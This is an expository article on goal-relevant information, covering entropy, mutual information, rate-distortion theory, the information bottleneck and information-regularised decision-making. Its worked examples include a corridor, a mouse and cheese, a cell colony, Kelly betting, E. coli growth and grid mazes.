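# Goal-relevant information: how many bits an agent needs to pursue a goal

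## Background: information, decisions and the perception-action loop

Goal-relevant information is the part of what an agent could know about the world that it needs to reach its goal. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a thermostat. A thermostat only needs to detect whether the room is colder than the setting. A taxi driver needs much more information, but still only a small fraction of what is visible through the windscreen. Researchers in several fields have tried to measure how much information an agent needs in bits, the unit of information theory. The number depends on the goal, the surroundings and how well the agent has to do.

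One reason to measure how much information an agent needs comes from biology. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, argues that because processing information takes up resources, organisms should tend to process only as much as they need.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The units of information come from telephone engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted to know how fast a channel can carry messages. He treated the meaning of the messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem and considered instead how many different messages were possible and how likely each one was.

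Entropy measures that uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Entropy is also a code length. Shannon gives the example of a source that emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits, and the code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, because the most common letter gets the shortest codeword.

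The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, a word that Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. The natural logarithm gives what Shannon called natural units and most people now call nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a fair coin flip, which has one bit of entropy, has about 0.69 nats. Papers that involve a lot of calculus tend to use nats, so figures from different papers may need converting before they can be compared.

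Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known. Shannon's example is a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets 1 in 100 wrong. It is tempting to say that 990 bits a second get through. The right figure is 919, because the receiver does not know which digits are the wrong ones, and that ignorance costs 81 bits a second. If half the digits were wrong, the receiver would still have 500 correct ones each second by luck, and the mutual information would be zero. Mutual information is symmetric, and it vanishes only when the two variables are independent.

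KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

The KL divergence of p from q is the average extra code length that results from using a code built for q when the outcomes follow p. In Shannon's four-letter example, an engineer who wrongly believed the letters were equally likely would give each a two-digit word and use 2 digits per letter instead of 1.75, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that can occur under p. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the true joint distribution of X and Y from the one they would have if they were independent.

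### The perception-action loop

Unlike the receiver in Shannon's theory, an agent acts on what it senses. Its action changes the world, and the changed world determines what it senses next. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, draw this perception-action loop as a causal chain unrolled in time. In notation slightly different from theirs, the state of the world S produces a sensor reading O, which updates the agent's memory M. The memory determines the action A, and the action and the old state together produce the next state.

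For an agent without memory each round is a simple chain, S → O → A, in which the world affects the action only by way of the reading. Every chain of this kind obeys the data processing inequality:

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;O).

An agent's action cannot carry more information about the world than its sensor delivered. If a light sensor outputs only "bright" or "dark", it delivers at most 1 bit, and later processing cannot raise the amount of information about the world in the agent's action above that limit. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of self-supervised learning, likewise states that a compressed version of a signal cannot convey more about a target than the original signal.

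Memory complicates this a little. A blindfolded walker who remembers turning left at the last corner knows something about where he is that his current sensor readings don't contain. If an agent has memory, its action can carry no more information about the state than its current reading and its memory hold together. Much of the theory avoids this difficulty by studying a simpler agent. Tishby and Polani's agent sees the full state and has no memory, so S and O are the same variable.

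The idea that control requires information is nearly as old as information theory. In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed the law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator can keep an outcome steady against many kinds of disturbance only if it has enough different responses. Tishby and Polani describe later information-theoretic work on the perception-action loop as a revival of his efforts. Ashby's law counts the available responses but doesn't account for tasks in which some mistakes are worse than others, which require a model of reward.

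### Tasks, policies and value

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s,a,s′) for that move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

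Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + V(s′)].

In words, the value of a state is the expected reward of the next move plus the expected value of the state that move leads to. Many authors also multiply V(s′) by a discount factor slightly below one, so that distant rewards count for less. Q(s,a) denotes the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy after that.

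This small example, used again below, applies the equation. A corridor has five cells, with the goal in the middle one. The agent starts in one of the other four, each equally likely, and moves left or right. Every step gives a reward of −1, and an agent that steps into an end wall stays where it is. An agent that always heads for the goal needs one step from a neighbouring cell and two from an end cell, so the values are −1 and −2, or −1.5 on average. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to choose each move, it goes from a neighbouring cell to the goal or the end cell with equal probability, so V(near) = −1 + ½V(end). From the end cell, V(end) = −1 + ½V(near) + ½V(end). Solving these equations gives V(near) = −4 and V(end) = −6, an average of −5.

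### Three counts of bits, and a price

The phrase "the information an agent needs" can refer to at least three different numbers, which are easy to confuse.

The sensor supplies I(S;O) bits about the state. If the agent in the corridor can read its cell number, the sensor supplies 2 bits at the first move, because there are four equally likely starting cells.

The policy information, I(S;A), measures in bits how strongly the action depends on the state. The agent that heads for the goal uses 1 bit at its first move, because it goes right from the two cells on the left and left from the two on the right. The coin-tosser uses none. Polani calls such an agent "blind" because it behaves the same way, perhaps randomly, in every state.

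The number of bits a task requires for a given level of value is the smallest policy information with which any policy can reach that level. This minimum is the relevant information, the subject of the next section. A particular policy may use more. For example, an agent with four buttons, two that move it left and two that move it right, could press a different button in each of the four cells. That policy would use 2 bits and would reach the goal no sooner than one that uses 1 bit. How much an agent's behaviour varies with its surroundings therefore gives an upper limit on what the task requires at that level of performance, and the requirement may be well below it.

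Moving the goal changes how much information the agent needs, even if the sensor stays the same. If the goal is at the right-hand end of the corridor, "always go right" is an optimal policy, so the agent needs none of the 2 bits the sensor supplies.

All of these are amounts of information. The value of information, which Ronald Howard introduced into decision analysis in 1966, is the extra reward a decision-maker can expect from knowing some variable. Tishby and Polani warn against confusing it with what they call "valuable information", which they measure in bits. In the corridor with the goal in the middle, a memoryless agent averages a reward of −1.5 if it can always tell which side of the goal it is on, and at best −5 if it is blind, so knowing the side is worth 3.5 units of reward. If each step gave a reward of −10 instead of −1, knowing the side would be worth 35, but it would still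 be 1 bit. The sensor's other bit, which distinguishes the end cell from its neighbour, adds no reward.

### Coding with a tolerated error

In the corridor, an agent using 0 bits averages a reward of −5, and one using 1 bit averages −1.5. Most of the interesting cases are between these points, where an agent accepts somewhat less reward to use less information. The mathematics for this trade-off already existed in the theory of lossy compression, where an engineer shortens a message by allowing some errors.

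Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give a compact account of that theory, which goes back to Shannon and Kolmogorov. Let X be the original signal and X̂ the compressed version, and let a distortion function d(x,x̂) state how bad it is to represent x by x̂. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = the smallest I(X;X̂) for which the average distortion is at most D.

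Consider a record of fair coin tosses, with distortion measured as the share of wrong entries. If 1% may be wrong, R(D) is 0.92 bits per toss, the same figure as for Shannon's noisy line. It falls to about half a bit at 11% and to zero at 50%, so allowing the first few errors saves the most bits.

To find the best code, one minimises I(X;X̂) + β × (average distortion), where β sets the price of distortion in bits. The solution has the form

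p(x̂|x) ∝ p(x̂) exp[−β d(x,x̂)].

The code weights each codeword by how often it is used overall, p(x̂), and by how well it represents x. At low β, the choice depends mostly on overall frequency, while at high β the code almost always picks the codeword that represents x best. Because p(x̂) and the code depend on each other, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes each from the other in turn, and this process converges.

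The message problem becomes a decision problem when the state replaces X, the action replaces X̂ and lost reward replaces distortion. Polani notes that the resulting problem is almost identical to the original one. If the agent in the corridor heads the right way only nine times in ten, its policy information at the first move drops from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, while its average journey lengthens from 1.5 steps to about 1.8. Nearly half the information therefore shortened the journey by only about 0.3 steps. In a task with many steps, however, the reward lost through an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so the policy has to satisfy the Bellman equation and the coding equations simultaneously.

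A figure like 0.53 bits is hard to interpret for a single decision, because coding theorems are about long sequences and guarantee such rates only on average. Tishby and Polani suggest supposing either that the agent repeats the task indefinitely or that it shares one pool of processing power among many decisions at once. They expect either interpretation to connect their theory to the coding theorems, but they leave the demonstration to later work. For an agent that makes one decision once, then, 0.53 bits is a sound measure of how far the action depends on the state, but it is less clear that it measures the size of any piece of hardware.

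Rate-distortion theory also needs someone to supply the distortion function, and Tishby and colleagues thought this its main weakness. Nobody can write down the correct distortion for speech, because nobody knows exactly which features of the sound matter to a listener. Often, though, a second variable Y is available that settles what matters, such as a transcript of the words. Their information bottleneck looks for a compressed version X̂ that keeps what X has to tell about Y and drops the rest, by minimising

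I(X̂;X) − β I(X̂;Y).

At β = 0 the code maps every x to a single codeword, and as β grows it keeps finer detail. The user no longer has to choose a distortion function, because the derivation produces one, the KL divergence between the distribution of Y given x and the distribution of Y given x̂.

Mutual information was at first an intuitive choice for the information bottleneck method. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the method was linked to a well-posed coding problem only later, through a form of lossy coding in which the receiver assigns probabilities to the possible values and is penalized according to how unlikely it rated the true one.

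For an agent, the natural candidate for Y is its actions. Tishby and Polani use the agent's actions to define which information is relevant, and use reward to determine which actions are worth getting right.

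## A single choice: the fewest bits that a good decision needs

Relevant information is easiest to define for an agent that makes one choice and then stops. The agent sees a state s, which occurs with probability p(s), and takes an action a. Nothing happens afterwards, so Q(s,a) is simply the reward for taking action a in state s. In symbols, the relevant information for a required average reward v is

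R(v) = the smallest I(S;A) over all policies whose average reward is at least v.

An early version of the idea lacked the adjustable v. Polani, Martinetz and Kim (2001), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance*, considered only the best actions in each state and assumed that the agent picks among them with equal probability. Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006), in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, later pointed out two problems with this method. One is that it ignores how much worse the other actions are. Suppose a quiz show candidate can open one of two doors, one hiding 100,000 units of prize money and the other nothing. Knowing which door to open takes 1 bit. If the poorer door hides 99,999 units, the 2001 method still gives 1 bit, although hardly anyone would go to any trouble to learn which door is better.

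The other problem is needless variation in behaviour. Suppose two states are equally likely, and only action 1 is good in the first, while actions 1 and 2 are equally good in the second. An agent that breaks the tie at random uses 0.31 bits, because its behaviour differs between the states. An agent that always takes action 1 does just as well and uses 0 bits. Taking the minimum over policies solves this problem, and lowering v slightly solves the problem of the doors.

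Salge's doctoral thesis, *Information-Theoretic Models of Social Interaction*, gives some small payoff tables with four equally likely states and four actions. If each state has its own best action, the agent needs 2 bits to choose perfectly. If the states form two pairs and both states in a pair have the same best actions, it needs 1 bit. It needs none if one action is best in every state, or if the reward depends only on the state, because then its choice doesn't affect the reward.

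### Deriving the best policy

To find the whole curve R(v), one gives reward a price β and minimises

I(S;A) − β × (average reward).

This is the rate-distortion problem again, and a short derivation of its solution uses only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Let q(a) be any distribution over actions, and define

F(π,q) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π(a|s) [ln(π(a|s)/q(a)) − βQ(s,a)].

Write p(a) = Σₛ p(s)π(a|s) for how often the agent takes each action overall. Rearranging gives

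F(π,q) = I(S;A) + D(p(a)‖q(a)) − β × (average reward).

For a given policy, then, F is lowest when q(a) = p(a), and at that point it equals the quantity to be minimised. It remains to find the best policy for a given q. For a single state, the inner sum in F equals D(π‖π*) − ln Z(s), where

π*(a|s) = q(a) exp[βQ(s,a)] / Z(s),

and Z(s) is the sum of q(a) exp[βQ(s,a)] over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The divergence vanishes when π = π*, so π* is the best policy for that q. At the overall minimum both conditions hold, which gives

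π(a|s) ∝ p(a) exp[βQ(s,a)].

The agent starts from p(a), how often it takes each action overall, and shifts towards actions that yield high reward in the current state. With natural logarithms, β has units of nats per unit of reward.

Since p(a) depends on the policy in turn, the Blahut–Arimoto iteration finds the two together:

1. Choose β and guess p(a), giving every action some probability. An action that starts at zero stays at zero.
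2. For every state, compute π(a|s) from the formula.
3. Recompute p(a) by averaging the new policy over the states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.
5. Compute I(S;A) and the average reward. They are one point on the curve, and another β gives another point.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can raise F. For a single choice with fixed rewards, the procedure converges to the true minimum. Polani and colleagues carry this guarantee over from rate-distortion theory.

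### A mouse and a piece of cheese

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right with equal chance. The cheese is red, yellow, blue or white, also with equal chance and regardless of side. There are eight equally likely states, so the state holds 3 bits. The mouse runs left or right, and its reward is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. To find the cheese every time, the mouse needs only the 1 bit that tells it which side the cheese is on.

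Q(s,a) is the same for all four colours, so the formula gives the same π(a|s) for each colour at every β, not just when choices are perfect.

Now take β = ln 4, so that exp[βQ] is 4 for the side with the cheese and 1 for the other side. Start with a poor guess, a mouse that goes left 70% of the time. When the cheese is on the left, step 2 gives

π(left) = 0.7 × 4 / (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.90.

When the cheese is on the right, it gives 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 4) = 0.37. The average of the two is 0.64, which is the new p(left). The next two rounds give 0.59 and 0.56, and p(left) keeps falling towards 0.5. At 0.5 the mouse picks the correct side with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

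Its policy information is then

1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits,

where h(x) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities x and 1−x. The mouse's action has 1 bit of entropy overall, and 0.722 bits of it remain for someone who knows where the cheese is. A different mouse could always go left when the cheese is on the left, and go right only three times in five when it is on the right. That mouse also succeeds 80% of the time, but it uses 0.40 bits.

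As in lossy coding, avoiding the last few errors takes the most information. Succeeding 60% of the time takes only 0.03 bits and 90% takes 0.53, so going from 90% to 100% takes nearly as many bits as going from 50% to 90%.

With more than two actions, the best policy can be less obvious. In another of Salge's tables, each of the four states has one action worth 2, one worth 1 and two worth nothing, and the states again form pairs with the same two useful actions. Choosing perfectly takes 2 bits. Salge notes that an agent content with an average of 1.5 could manage with 1 bit, by learning which pair the state belongs to and tossing a coin between the two useful actions. The exponential formula achieves the same average with only 0.57 bits. At β = ln 3, the agent takes the best action nine times in fourteen, the second-best three times and each of the worthless ones once. It needs less information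 because it doesn't have to avoid the worthless actions altogether.

### A colony that must gamble to reproduce

The biological case in Polani and colleagues' 2006 paper is a colony of cells that can reproduce only once it reaches a certain size. They mention that such a model might apply to the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* and to *Volvox* algae.

The colony has s cells and needs 100. In each round it stakes some number a of them on reproducing. With probability 0.4 the staked cells double, and otherwise they all die. Either way, the colony loses a fixed share δ of the other s − a cells. With δ = 0.5, for example, a colony of 60 that stakes 50 reaches 105 with probability 0.4 and otherwise falls to 5. The colony can grow only by staking cells, even though each stake is more likely to fail than succeed. The game ends when the colony reaches 100 or dies out, and the value of the game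 is the probability of reaching 100.

Because the game has many rounds, Polani and colleagues alternated two calculations, using the Bellman equation to value the current policy and the exponential formula to improve the policy given those values. The procedure settled on one answer in every case they tried, though they had no proof that it must. These are their results, averaged over all starting sizes with equal weight:

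| Loss of persisting cells per round (δ) | Policy | Information per decision | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | optimal | 3.70 bits | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | optimal | 5.36 bits | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | optimal | 4.84 bits | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | slightly relaxed (β = 100) | 1.73 bits | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | almost blind | almost 0 bits | 0.20 |

At δ = 0.5, giving up one percentage point of success cuts the information needed by more than 60%. A colony that knows almost nothing about its own size still achieves over 70% of the best possible success rate. Most of the 4.84 bits therefore distinguish finely between colony sizes in ways that hardly affect the outcome. Reporting only the optimal figure would badly overstate how much a colony needs to know to do reasonably well.

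Polani and colleagues conclude that the method works in general for one-player games of this kind. They also set out some limits. Their figures cover the information that the colony uses, but not what it takes to obtain it. The policy belongs to the colony as a whole rather than to each cell, so the cells must somehow coordinate. The equal weight on all sizes is an assumption, and colonies that grow from a single cell would need a different p(s), which would change the number of bits. The figures are also per decision, and counting the information in a whole sequence of decisions is a separate problem.

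### When bits turn into growth

In some problems about growth, unlike in the colony, each bit adds a fixed amount of success. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that delivers the results of baseball games while he can still bet at even odds. If the wire is perfect, he can stake everything and double his money each time. If it is wrong with probability p and right with probability q = 1 − p, staking everything still gives the highest expected winnings, but he eventually goes broke.

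Kelly instead maximised the long-run growth rate, the average number of doublings per bet. The gambler should stake a fraction q − p of his capital each time, and the growth rate is then

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q,

which is exactly the rate at which the wire transmits information. With a wire that is right 80% of the time, he stakes 60% of his money and averages 0.278 doublings per bet, or growth of about 21%. This is the mouse's number again, though it answers a different question. For the mouse, 0.278 bits is the least information with which it can be right 80% of the time. For the gambler, it is the fastest growth that a wire of that accuracy allows.

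How much money a bit of information earns depends on whether the gambler can reinvest his winnings. Kelly considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. He should maximise his expected winnings on each bet, and his income no longer equals the information rate.

Organisms do reinvest, since offspring have offspring. A population can hedge by producing several types of individual, each suited to different conditions. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review of information in living systems, explains that if the population can also respond to a cue, the mutual information between cue and environment controls how much its maximum growth rate increases.

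In *Information and fitness*, Taylor, Tishby and Bialek (2007) thought this framework too restrictive because it makes growth a linear function of how a population or a gambler divides its resources. They let growth be any function f(g,s) of a cell's internal state g, such as how strongly it expresses a gene, and the conditions s around it. They looked for the fewest bits that g must carry about s for a given average growth rate. This minimum fits the definition of relevant information, with gene expression as the action, and the solution has the same exponential form.

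Taylor and colleagues applied it to measurements of how *E. coli* grows at different lactose levels and different expression levels of the genes that digest lactose. Adjusting expression could raise a cell's growth rate by at most about 1.6%. About 1% was possible with almost no information, if expression levels varied broadly across the population. The last 0.1% required well over one bit, so a cell that could only switch the genes on or off would be at a small disadvantage. They expected that disadvantage to matter over thousands of generations, and much sooner for a nutrient that really limits growth.

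The mouse never needs more than 1 bit, but a cell that can set gene expression to any level needs more and more information as it gets closer to the best level. Near maximum growth, halving the remaining shortfall takes another half bit for each gene the cell controls. Estimates of how much information real regulatory mechanisms can transmit were below three bits, and usually below two. Taylor and colleagues therefore conjectured that cells need nearly as much information as their machinery can carry.

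They also concluded that evolution selects for bits, since selection for faster growth raises the minimum a cell must have. That seems right, but meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee faster growth, because a cell would gain nothing from plenty of information about something irrelevant to growth.

A more recent result brings back a fixed exchange rate, for systems much simpler than bacteria. Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues (2025), in *Information bounds production in replicator systems*, analysed molecules that copy themselves in a flow reactor, a vessel with raw material flowing in and products flowing out. The environment varies, and each environment favours one replicator, R. The strategy is the mix of replicators present when a new phase begins. It may depend on some earlier event Y, such as the previous environment. If each phase lasts long enough for the favoured replicator to take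 over, and the total amount of dissolved material starts near its steady level, the highest average output is

P* − γ − Ω [H(R) − I(R;Y)].

Here P* is what the output would be if every phase lasted forever, and γ doesn't depend on the mix. Ω converts nats into output and is larger when material flows through quickly and the winning replicators are slow. Information from Y therefore raises the maximum output by Ω × I(R;Y).

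The best mix differs from Kelly's bets, in which the gambler divides his money in proportion to the probabilities. Slow replicators should get more than a proportional share, because they take longer to catch up if they start from a small amount. The probabilities in H and I are weighted in the same way, so environments that favour slow replicators count for more than their frequency alone would imply.

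Piñero and colleagues applied the bound in simulations of two synthetic molecules, one of which outcompetes the other in weak light and the other in strong light. Between the light phases, the reactor closes and the molecules slowly convert into each other. If the conversion stops before equilibrium, the mix still depends on the light in the last phase, so it carries information about the next phase when light conditions are correlated over time. No part of the system senses anything in the usual meaning of the word. Piñero and colleagues propose a laboratory test of the effect.

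### The same task in a different body

How many bits a task needs also depends on what the agent's actions do. Polani studied this in an 11 × 11 grid. The agent can move north, east, south or west, and steps and walls work as they do in the corridor.

With the goal in the north-east corner, the best policy needs about 0.166 bits per step and averages −10.1. In 100 of the 120 cells other than the goal, north and east are equally good, so the agent can toss a coin. In the other 20, along the north and east walls, only one of the two moves is right, and choosing it takes 1 bit. The average over the grid is therefore 20/120, or about 0.17 bits. An agent that ignores its position and always tosses the coin still averages −14.5, because once it reaches one of these walls, it can only move along the wall towards the corner.

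With the goal in the centre, the best average improves to −5.5 because the goal is nearer. But a central goal takes more information, as it did in the corridor, and the agent now needs 1.17 bits per step. A blind agent can only wander at random, and averages about −205.

Polani then put the goal back in the corner and shuffled the action labels. All four moves were still available in each cell, but their labels varied from cell to cell in a fixed pattern. The shortest routes were unchanged, so the best average was still −10.1, and someone watching the agent walk to the corner could not tell that the labels had been shuffled. The agent now needed more than 1.1 bits per step, about seven times as many as before, and a blind agent scored below −222.

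Polani takes this as a precise example of how an agent's body can reduce its mental work. If "north" means roughly the same thing everywhere, the agent can rely on that regularity instead of looking up the meaning in each cell. The number of bits therefore depends on the list of actions as well as the task. This matters when measuring information from behaviour, because a robot's figure could change a great deal depending on whether one counts its motor commands or its movements across the floor.

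Other agents can also affect how much information an agent needs. In *Information-theoretic Cost of Decision-making in Joint Action*, two agents with separate controllers move one object around a grid. They need less information the more they collaborate, and more when they work against each other.

### Which distinctions an agent can drop

The results so far give numbers of bits, but one can also ask which states an agent may treat as the same. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, works this out for a system that has already gathered its evidence and must compress it before acting. Walsh measures loss as regret, the reward for the best action minus the reward for the action taken. The rate-regret function gives the fewest bits needed for each tolerated level of average regret, and its solution is again the exponential formula. Walsh presents this as an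 interpretation, not a new general theorem.

For zero regret, two states may share a code exactly when they have the same best action. If every state has just one best action, the number of bits needed is the entropy of the best action. For the mouse, that is 1 bit. If blue cheese were poisonous and the mouse could also stay put, its best actions would be left, right and stay, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. It would then need 1.56 bits, because it would have to tell blue from the other colours, though still not red from yellow.

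Walsh breaks ties between equally good actions by a fixed rule, which is convenient but can waste information. In Polani's grid with the goal in the corner, suppose the agent always goes north where north and east are equally good. It then goes east only in the ten cells along the north wall, and it needs 0.41 bits, the entropy of its action. If it tosses a coin in the tied cells instead, it needs only 0.17 bits and reaches the goal just as fast.

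In Walsh's main example, two states of evidence both give 90% confidence in the same conclusion, but the sources are sound in one and fragile in the other. Acting at once is worth 0.50 if the sources are sound and −0.10 if they are fragile, while checking first is worth 0.35 either way. A system that keeps only the confidence figure must do the same thing in both cases. If the cases are equally likely, its best option is always to check, for an average of 0.35. A system that also records whether the sources were sound can act in the first case and check in the second, for an average of 0.425. The first system loses 0.075 because it merges two states that have different best actions.

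When some regret is acceptable, the agent can merge more states, but it has to judge each group as a whole. It may be fine to merge state 1 with state 2, and state 2 with state 3, even though merging all three would cause too much regret. Walsh also shows that if average regret is at most ε, then the probability of a wrong choice in a state where the best action leads by at least γ is at most ε/γ. For example, with a tolerated regret of 0.01, the agent can make mistakes with a regret of 0.1 or more at most 10% of the time. It can make mistakes much more often where the alternatives are nearly as good.

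All of this holds for one decision at a time. Walsh points out that a detail that doesn't affect the present action may still be worth keeping if it changes what the system remembers, and so what it does later.

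## A maze: counting the information in a whole route

Most tasks take many decisions, and an average number of bits per decision can be a poor guide to what the whole task requires. In Polani's 11 × 11 grid with the goal in the north-east corner, the figure of 0.17 bits per step gives every cell equal weight, but an agent heading for the corner spends more time in some cells than in others. From a random start, an agent that tosses a coin in the tied cells takes 10.1 steps on average, of which 4.4 are along a wall and need 1 bit each. When cells are weighted by the time the agent spends in them, the same policy uses 0.43 bits per step.

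An agent's choices also determine which decisions it will face later. Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, compare following a well-trodden path with navigating through dense forest. Finding the start of the path may take some attention, but following it takes very little. A hiker who minimises the information used at each junction separately counts the attention needed to find the path but ignores the attention needed later to cross the forest.

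### Information-to-go

Tishby and Polani begin by comparing routes to codes in order to count the information in a whole sequence of decisions. One can redraw any maze so that each junction is a roundabout, where a driver only decides whether to take the next exit or carry on. A route is then a string of binary digits. If every move has its intended result, the starting point and the string determine where the driver ends up, and joining two strings gives a longer route. The decision complexity of the route between two places is the length of the shortest string that connects them.

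This simple count doesn't work if moves have random results or the task never ends. It also charges a full digit for every decision, even one that the driver makes the same way every time. Tishby and Polani's general measure, information-to-go, is a KL divergence instead. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, and the states and actions that follow are s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. The information-to-go is

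J(s,a) = the average of log₂ [ p(s₁,a₁,s₂,a₂,…|s,a) / ( p̂(s₁) π̂(a₁) p̂(s₂) π̂(a₂) … ) ].

The numerator is the true probability of that future. The denominator is its probability under a simpler prior, which treats all the future states and actions as independent. In this prior, p̂(s) gives every state the same probability, and π̂(a) = Σₛ p̂(s)π(a|s) is how often the agent would take each action if it were equally likely to be anywhere. (Other priors lead to other measures.) J(s,a) is therefore the average number of extra bits needed to code the agent's future with this prior instead of with full knowledge of the maze, the policy and the starting point.

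The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the next action depends only on the next state. The logarithm therefore splits into a sum over steps, which gives a recursion:

J(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) { log₂ [P(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)] + Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) ( log₂ [π(a′|s′)/π̂(a′)] + J(s′,a′) ) }.

This is the Bellman equation with information in place of reward. Each step contributes two amounts of information. The logarithm containing P is the environment's response, which measures how much more predictable the next state becomes given the present state and action. The logarithm containing π is the agent's decision complexity, now extended to random moves. It measures how far the agent's behaviour in the next state departs from its usual mix of actions.

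In a maze with 64 cells where moves always succeed, each move picks out one cell among 64, so the environment's response is 6 bits per step. If the agent uses the four directions equally often overall, and only one of them is right in the next cell, the decision complexity in that cell is 2 bits. If any direction will do, the agent can keep its usual mix of directions and the decision complexity is zero.

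### The free energy and its equations

To trade information against reward, Tishby and Polani minimise

F(s,a) = J(s,a) − βQ(s,a),

which they call the free energy, after a similar quantity in physics. Since J and Q both obey recursions of the same form, F does too. With natural logarithms,

F(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) { ln [P(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)] − βR(s,a,s′) + Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) ( ln [π(a′|s′)/π̂(a′)] + F(s′,a′) ) }.

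For fixed π̂ and fixed later values of F, the same argument as for a single choice gives the best policy:

π*(a|s) = π̂(a) exp[−F(s,a)] / Z(s),

where Z(s) again makes the probabilities add up to one. For a single choice, the exponent was βQ(s,a). Now it is βQ(s,a) − J(s,a), so the policy favours an action if it leads to high reward and marks it down if it leads to a future that takes a lot of information.

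This gives an algorithm that combines the Bellman equation with the Blahut–Arimoto iteration:

1. Choose β and start with a guess for the policy and for F.
2. Update F in every state with the recursion.
3. Compute the new policy from π̂ and F.
4. Recompute π̂ by averaging the policy over all states, and go back to step 2 until the numbers settle.

Tishby and Polani found that this converged to a single policy for every finite β they tried. They believed convergence could be proved along the usual lines but left the proof to a later paper. The proof for a single choice doesn't simply carry over. It relies on the fact that averaging the policy over the states never raises the quantity being minimized, because both use the same probabilities for the states. For a route, the average gives all states equal weight, but the quantity being minimized depends on which states the agent visits.

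Later work proved convergence for related problems. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) contains an algorithm that sweeps forward in time to find how likely each state is, then backward to find the values, and repeats until it converges. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) has a convergence proof for another Blahut–Arimoto scheme, in which the error after M rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/M. Both methods penalize the dependence of actions on states but leave out the environment's response, so the convergence results don't cover Tishby and Polani's own equations.

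### What happened in the maze

Tishby and Polani tried the method on a small grid maze. The agent started in the lower left corner and had to reach a target in the upper right. Every step gave a reward of −1 until the agent reached the target, where it stayed without further penalty.

At low β, the agent walked almost at random. It still ended up at the target, because it could not leave once it got there, but it took a long time to reach it. As β rose, the policy became less random and the route shorter. Plotting reward against information-to-go gave a curve like the rate-distortion curve, with more information allowing a shorter route.

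At very high β, the policy is as good as any that an ordinary planning method would find. Many policies may share the highest value, and an ordinary method stops at any one of them, while Tishby and Polani's method selects one with the least information-to-go. They also point out an advantage of the softer policies at finite β. The KL terms bound how much the total reward can vary between runs, and the policies that minimise these terms have the tightest bound.

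The experiment was a demonstration on one maze. Tishby and Polani say they weren't trying to produce an efficient algorithm, and they didn't compare theirs with others.

### Three hard steps or five easy ones

A small example shows how β changes the route. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One branch reaches the goal in 3 steps, but the agent needs 3 bits to find its way along it. The other takes 5 steps and needs no information, because it is a moving walkway that carries the agent along whatever it does. Each step costs 1 unit of reward. Counting only the agent's own bits, the free energies are

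short route: 3 + 3β
long route: 5β.

They are equal at β = 1.5, where β is the number of bits the agent is willing to process to save one step. The short route saves two steps for 3 bits, so it is worth taking only if β is greater than 1.5.

The switch is gradual because the policy is an exponential function of the free energy F. Each extra bit of free energy halves the odds of choosing a route. If the agent uses the two opening moves equally often overall, it takes the short route twice as often as the long one at β = 2, and 128 times as often at β = 5.

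In *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, Tiomkin and Tishby (2017) found a switch of this kind in a maze of 625 cells. They measured directed information, which is how much information flows from the states to the actions over time. At β = 0.05, the agent's best path went through a narrow door. At β = 0.005, the agent took a longer path that avoided the door, because it could no longer use enough information to go through reliably. On the path through the door, the agent needed the most information at the entrance, the 31st state. Tiomkin and Tishby argue that a designer should take this peak into account when choosing the agent's processor. The total for the whole route doesn't show whether a processor is fast enough for the hardest step.

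### Bits that the environment processes

Counting the environment's bits as well changes the comparison between the two routes. In a maze of 16 cells with reliable moves, the environment's response adds 4 bits to every step. The short route then totals 3 + 12 = 15 bits and the long route 20, before counting any reward. The short route also has the higher reward, so it is better at every β, and the calculation doesn't help an agent that needs to reduce its own processing.

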